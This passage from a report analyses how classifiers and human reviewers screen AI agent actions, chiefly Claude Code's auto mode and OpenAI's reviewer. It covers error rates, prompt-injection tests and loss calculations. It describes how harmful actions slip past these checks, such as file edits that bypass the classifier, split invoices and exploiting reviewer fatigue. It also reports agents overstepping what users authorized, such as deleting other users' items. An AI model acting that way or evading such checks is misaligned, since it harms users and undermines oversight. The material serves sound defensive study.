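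None of this applies yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed them. They will now take effect on 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For high-risk AI built into products, the law firm VdA gives a date of 2 August 2028. Annex III includes systems that screen job applicants, like the hiring agent in HAT-Lab. An agent that only pays suppliers probably falls outside it, so the invoice company would have to decide for itself how much review it needs.

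## Using a classifier to screen actions before or instead of a person

A classifier can check each action first, so that less depends on tired reviewers. It can pass suspicious actions to a person or refuse them itself. Auto mode in Claude Code mostly refuses them itself. It is the best documented system of this kind, because Anthropic has published its design and error rates and outside researchers have tested it. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, both in a terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

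### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, block it or require the user's approval. It then allows most actions that only read data, and most edits to files in the agent's working folder. The classifier checks nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests.

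The check has two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

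The classifier applies more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company and turning off logs. It also has to work out what the user authorized. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized, even if that choice serves the user's goal.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't use them to mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something similar. It leaves out the results because they may contain injected instructions. If a web page contains an instruction to send a password to a stranger, the classifier never receives it but can still refuse the call that would send the password. A separate filter scans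 tool results for injections and warns the agent about them.

If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, a classifier without tool results can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. Such a classifier would also miss the cleaning firm's duplicate bill, because it would receive the manager's request and the call to pay £4,200 but not the invoice or the record of last week's payment.

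When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The coding tool Cursor gives its classifier more access. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it can open files in the project, so it can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it.

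When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

Users can write a rule that always requires their approval before the agent runs particular commands. They can also tell the agent "don't push" in conversation, and the classifier will block attempts to upload code. But that instruction may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

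### Error rates by stage

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for each stage.

| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It also sometimes clears a dangerous action by mistake. It cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40 out of 10,000, but raises the number of overeager actions missed from about three to nine out of 52.

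The sample has only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do so. The request relates to the action but doesn't authorize it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

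### What a flag means when danger is rare

Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false flags than true ones when few actions are dangerous. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, so 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones and 99,900 harmless ones. At the March error rates, the first stage flags about 93 of the dangerous actions and 8,490 of the harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags are true. After the second stage, flags remain on 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones, so about 17% are true.

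In general, if *h* is the share of actions that are dangerous, then:

share of flags that are true = *h* × catch rate ÷ (*h* × catch rate + (1 − *h*) × false alarm rate)

The answer depends heavily on *h*, which companies rarely know.

| Dangerous actions | True flags after the first stage | True flags after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

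This matters if a person has to review the flags. Suppose the invoice company used such a classifier on its 80 daily payments and emails, with the same error rates and one harmful item in 1,000. Over 25 working days, the agent would propose 2,000 items, two of them harmful. The first stage alone would send the manager about 172 flags, nearly all of them false. The manager would probably start approving the flagged items without much thought, as people do with ordinary approval prompts.

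With both stages, the manager would get about ten flags in those 25 days, and one or two would be real. That leaves time to check each one properly, and one real threat in every six flags is closer to the conditions in which people did well in experiments. But the manager would still find most flags false, and might release a harmful item that the classifier had caught. Like any other warning, the flag should therefore come with a reason that the manager can check. The manager may also pay less attention to unflagged items, including the 17% of harmful ones that the classifier misses.

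Auto mode avoids much of this problem by returning blocked actions to the agent, which can usually try again after a false alarm without involving a person. It asks the user only after repeated blocks. If false alarms were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times (0.004³), so three blocks in a row suggest a shared cause. The agent may be pursuing something it shouldn't, but Anthropic says the cause is usually that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

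OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, which considers only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from use inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer and it refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. The example shows how rarely the system interrupts people, but not how many of the seven refusals were correct. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

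### The evidence behind the new default

Anthropic published more tests in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. In the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. The commands were clearly dangerous, however, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the classifier catches actions that look reasonable but go further than the user wanted. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used, or how many harmless ones the classifier blocked in the same sessions.

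Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier against deliberate attacks by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

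Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8% of them, so the improvement seems to extend to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether the new version raises more false alarms.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to study prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Little of this is due to the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

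The attackers had also developed their methods against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and couldn't adapt them to the models in the test. Repeating a scenario ten times provides less information than running ten different scenarios. If each of the 72 scenarios is counted only once, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

The same test provides better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, so it may perform differently now.

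Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for that harm. Serious harm, meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

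This comparison doesn't show that auto mode made sessions safer, because the shares also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 24 in every 10,000 sessions caused serious harm in both modes, and the systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged a total of 381 sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 1,000 per 10,000 in auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and they may have used manual approval for riskier work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

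### When the request is ambiguous

An independent test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how auto mode handles requests that leave the exact target unclear. They wrote 128 requests to delete code branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs and restart services. Each environment contained items that the agent was allowed to change and similar ones that it wasn't, such as another user's jobs, and an answer key defined which were which.

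The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected an item outside the permitted set, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0%. The rate was this high partly because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which skip the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the file that listed the stored items. This had the same effect, but auto mode treated it as routine editing.

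The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it checked. It blocked 27 of the 91 harmful actions (29.7%) and missed the other 64. It blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions (31.9%), so its decisions did not distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult, while Anthropic used incidents from ordinary work. Another model judged all the actions, and a person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44. The test also predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August.

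*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test of the same 128 requests on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope (54%), compared with 93% for Codex and 80% for Qwen Code. When the researchers submitted those 24 actions twice more, the classifier approved 10 and then 16, so it may block an action on one occasion and allow it on another.

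Much of the problem lay in the requests, because a classifier can't reliably enforce a rule it doesn't have. For 132 of the 143 actions outside the permitted scope, neither the request nor the earlier tool results contained the rule that made the action wrong. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating whose items the agent could change and where, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%.

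Clear rules also made tool results more useful. In tests of several models with a common checking procedure, supplying the tool results didn't reduce misses overall without the added sentence. With it, the results cut the miss rate for cancelled jobs from 60% to 4%, because the command contained only a job number and the owner's name appeared in an earlier search result. Withholding tool results protects Anthropic's classifier from injected text, but it can also leave it unable to apply a rule the user stated clearly. The study didn't include injected text in the tool results, so it doesn't show which risk is greater.

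The added sentence also helped the agents, none of which proposed an action outside the permitted scope in 384 new runs. But the sentences came from the answer key, and real users will sometimes forget a condition or get one wrong. Even so, the invoice manager would do better to write "pay invoices that match an open order from a supplier on file, up to £5,000" than "pay whatever is outstanding".

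### Replacing the approval prompt

Anthropic argues for making auto mode the default by comparing it with how users handle approval prompts. Users approve 97% of them, and many turn the prompts off. Compared with that, Anthropic argues, a classifier that misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands is a large improvement, and it lets the agent work for hours without stopping.

Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. When it announced the new default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But users now have to remember to switch modes or write a rule that requires an approval prompt. A company could write such a rule once for everyone, so that the review doesn't depend on each employee remembering.

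Simon Willison, who proposed the dual LLM pattern, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison was more worried about prompt injection than about accidents, and wanted independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result. Willison prefers to limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a successful attack can do little harm. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an outside researcher had got harmful code past auto mode, and again argued for sandboxes and restricted network access.

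Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In its May post on containment, it wrote that model-based defences will never be completely effective and so can't stand alone. Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode are separate features that work together. The disagreement is mainly about whether a classifier is enough protection when an agent still has wide access.

Willison's argument is strongest where an attacker can keep trying. If each attack had a 7% chance of getting past the classifier, ten independent attempts in separate sessions would give the attacker about a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Honest mistakes can also recur, but nobody adjusts them to find the classifier's weaknesses.

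Nobody has tested auto mode on supplier payments, so the invoice company should first try a classifier alongside its existing reviews. If the classifier performs well, it could replace the approval prompt for routine payments to suppliers on file, where the policy check limits each payment to £5,000. For a payment to a new account, someone should still phone the supplier, even if the classifier finds nothing wrong.

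## Calculating what limits and review achieve together

If a classifier replaces the approval prompt for routine payments, it will miss some harmful ones, and the payment limit will determine how much each miss can cost. A short calculation shows how much protection the two controls give together. It uses three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a plan is harmful, whether through an attack or a mistake.
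- *d* is the catch rate, the share of harmful plans that review stops.
- *C* is the largest loss that the limits allow one plan to cause.

### Two formulas

A harmful plan does damage only if review misses it, so the chance that a given plan is harmful and runs is *p*(1 − *d*). If it runs, it can lose at most *C*. Assuming that harmless plans lose nothing:

expected loss per plan ≤ *p*(1 − *d*)*C*

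For *n* plans, the bound is *n* times as large. The chance that one plan causes no harm is 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). If the plans are independent, the chance that none of them causes harm is that number raised to the power *n*, so:

chance that at least one harmful plan runs = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan similarly, by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the debt they would lose and the amount owed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts this to agents by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity and its blast radius. The severity term falls if the company can detect and reverse the harm in time. The bound above is more cautious because it assumes the company recovers nothing.

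### A month of invoices

At 40 invoices a day, the invoice agent writes 1,000 plans in 25 working days. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful. Review catches either 13.6% of harmful plans, the testers' rate in Anthropic's experiment, or 89%, the classifier's rate on the same commands. The company limits each plan to either £10,000 or £500.

| Catch rate | Limit per plan | Chance that a harmful plan runs | Bound on expected loss | Worst single loss |
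|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | £10,000 | 58% | £8,640 | £10,000 |
| 13.6% | £500 | 58% | £432 | £500 |
| 89% | £10,000 | 10% | £1,100 | £10,000 |
| 89% | £500 | 10% | £55 | £500 |

A better catch rate makes losses rarer but doesn't change the size of the worst single loss. A tighter limit makes every loss smaller, including the worst, but not less frequent. In this example, the better catch rate divides the expected loss by about 8 and the tighter limit by 20, so together they divide it by about 157.

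The expected loss is an average over many months. With the 89% catch rate and the £10,000 limit, the company would lose nothing in about nine months out of ten, but could lose £10,000 or more in the other. If one such loss would ruin it, the company needs a lower limit, however good its reviewers are. But a £500 limit would also block the cleaning firm's £4,200 bill, and the formula leaves out the cost of handling that bill by hand.

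These chances also rise with the number of plans. At 2,000 plans, the 10% chance becomes about 20% and the 58% chance becomes 82%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same formula to a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That model would give one harmful answer a day on average, but none on about 37% of days.

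### Adding a person to the classifier

If two reviewers with catch rates *d*₁ and *d*₂ miss things independently, the chance that both miss a harmful plan is (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂). Anthropic published enough detail to test this for its testers and its classifier:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
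| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and the testers missed commands independently of each other, together they would catch 90.5% of them. They actually caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. The two rates are close only because the classifier caught 937 of those 943. With independent misses, the testers would catch about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught 6. They did worst on the commands where the company would most need them. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, unless many testers saw the same few commands.

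For the invoice company with a £10,000 limit, adding a reviewer like these testers to the classifier would lower the expected loss by at most £57 a month. If each review took a minute, the manager would spend almost 17 hours on reviews.

Checks that work in different ways may miss fewer of the same actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared fixed rules with language models acting as judges, on 560 actions that a safety check should block. The rules missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 5.2% in common, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

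Yang's test included no human reviewers and no attacker who adapted to the checks. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a collection they didn't cover well. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rules' own misses by 20%, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The invoice company should therefore judge a new check by what it catches that the existing ones miss.

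### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a plan costs time whether or not the plan is harmful. If a review costs *r* and a harmful plan would lose *L*, the review saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average. It is worth its cost when the saving exceeds *r*, which means:

*p* > *r* ÷ (*d* × *L*)

Suppose a one-minute review costs £0.50 of the manager's time, and a harmful plan loses as much as the limit allows. With a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing plans with a £10,000 limit pays if more than one in 2,720 is harmful. With a £500 limit, it pays only if more than one in 136 is harmful. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, the manager should review the £10,000 plans but let the £500 plans run without review, because the tighter limit makes reviewing them cost more than it saves.

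Running a classifier first makes review less valuable, because fewer harmful plans are left to find. After the 89% classifier, a reviewer who catches 5% of the remaining harmful plans is worth £0.50 a plan only if the limit is above about £88,000. For a reviewer who catches half of them, the limit must be above about £9,000. False alarms add to the cost of review. If the manager wrongly refuses 2% of harmless plans and each refusal costs £10 to sort out, *r* rises by about £0.20.

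Factories have long used a simpler version of this rule. In 1986, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming recommended inspecting every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one (Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a matching rule for agents that decide when to consult a person. Both rules assume that the check catches every error. If it catches 13.6% of them, the threshold is about seven times as high.

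If the reviewer takes over the task instead of approving or refusing it, the calculation must also include the reviewer's mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models this choice. Ignoring the cost of the agent's remaining steps, a handover is worthwhile when the agent's probability of error minus the reviewer's is greater than the cost of the handover divided by the cost of an error.

### When fewer reviews catch more

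These calculations assume that *d* stays the same however many items the manager reviews. Suppose *d* falls as the number of daily reviews, *m*, rises. If the company chooses items for review at random, the manager stops an average of *p* × *m* × *d*(*m*) harmful items a day. Each extra review adds a chance to catch a harmful item but slightly lowers the chance of catching one in every other review. Beyond some point, the manager stops fewer harmful items by reviewing more.

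Suppose the manager's catch rate is 60%, minus half a percentage point for every review that day. The agent proposes 80 payments and emails a day, and the riskiest quarter of them contains 70% of the harmful ones. The figures in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Reviews a day | Catch rate | Harmful items stopped, if chosen at random | Share of harmful items among the riskiest *m* | Harmful items stopped, if the riskiest are chosen |
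|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 12.5% | 70% | 35% |
| 40 | 40% | 20% | 90% | 36% |
| 60 | 30% | 22.5% | 98% | 29% |
| 80 | 20% | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Even if the manager picks 60 items at random, reviewing them stops more harm than reviewing all 80. Reviewing the 40 riskiest stops almost twice as much harm as reviewing all 80.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it checked only the 64% of actions that a model had scored as riskiest.

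An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by sending harmless requests first. In Turan's simulation, if the company reviewed 88% of routine actions, sending 50 harmless requests gave a malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it reviewed 26%, the attack didn't work until the attacker had sent about 100. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people.

The decline that Anthropic measured during sessions doesn't show whether fewer reviews would help. If attention declines over the day, later reviews don't make earlier ones worse, and the manager's company can put the riskiest items first. If a long queue makes the manager hurry from the start, the company has to shorten it.

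Busy reviewers have reason to hurry. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model reviewers whose time is also needed for other work. The busier they are, the more each check delays other work, so it makes sense to check only the riskier items. In one example, risky items became more common and the queue grew. The threshold for checking an item then rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so the reviewers let more through even though more needed checking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer.

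### Where the calculation breaks down

An attacker who controls a supplier's invoices can keep sending the kind of request that reviewers miss most often, for exactly the amount the limit allows. The average catch rate is then a poor measure of the risk, but *C* still holds as long as the attacker can't change the limit.

Nagaraj and Lee add that a single attack can at once make harm more likely, hide it from detection and extend its reach. Multiplying a separate average for each of these effects ignores the fact that they can occur together. In their simulation, which used invented parameters, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

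A limit on each plan also does little against an attacker who splits £10,000 into 20 invoices of £500. At a catch rate of 13.6%, about 17 get through and the expected loss is £8,640, the same as for a single £10,000 invoice without the lower limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines blast radius so that it shrinks as the agent uses up a total budget.

Failures may also happen together. Suppose a software update has a one-in-1,000 chance of making all of the month's 1,000 plans harmful, and the plans are otherwise safe. Without review, the expected number of harmful plans is still one. The chance of any harm is 0.1%, down from 63% when plans fail independently, but the worst monthly loss at £10,000 a plan is £10 million. The bank's £20,000 daily cap would reduce that to £500,000. Nagaraj and Lee point out that running more agents doesn't spread this risk if they all depend on the same model.

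The company probably doesn't know *p* either. If it tried 1,000 plans and found none harmful, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 1,000, which would triple every expected loss in the invoice example. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that small tests can miss behaviour that appears only at the scale of real use. They estimate how often such behaviour will occur by extrapolating from the test queries most likely to trigger it.

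Usage data gives only a rough guide. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitoring of tens of millions of internal coding runs produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That rate is below one in 10,000, but it excludes anything the monitor missed, and an alert about a coding agent isn't the same as a harmful payment. The agent's own estimate may not help either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared eight models' confidence with their accuracy and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 comparisons.

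The catch rate may itself depend on *p*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, where about 1% of all cases, including these, had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. The setting also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. If rarity does lower the catch rate, making harmful plans rarer would help less than the formula predicts, because reviewers would miss a larger share of those that remained.

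Finally, *C* is an amount of money, and a £500 payment limit doesn't reduce the harm from a leaked contract. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into a sum of money, and that a financial reserve can't undo the exposure. They therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm. For example, the invoice company could set a limit of zero on the number of confidential contracts the agent may send to outsiders.
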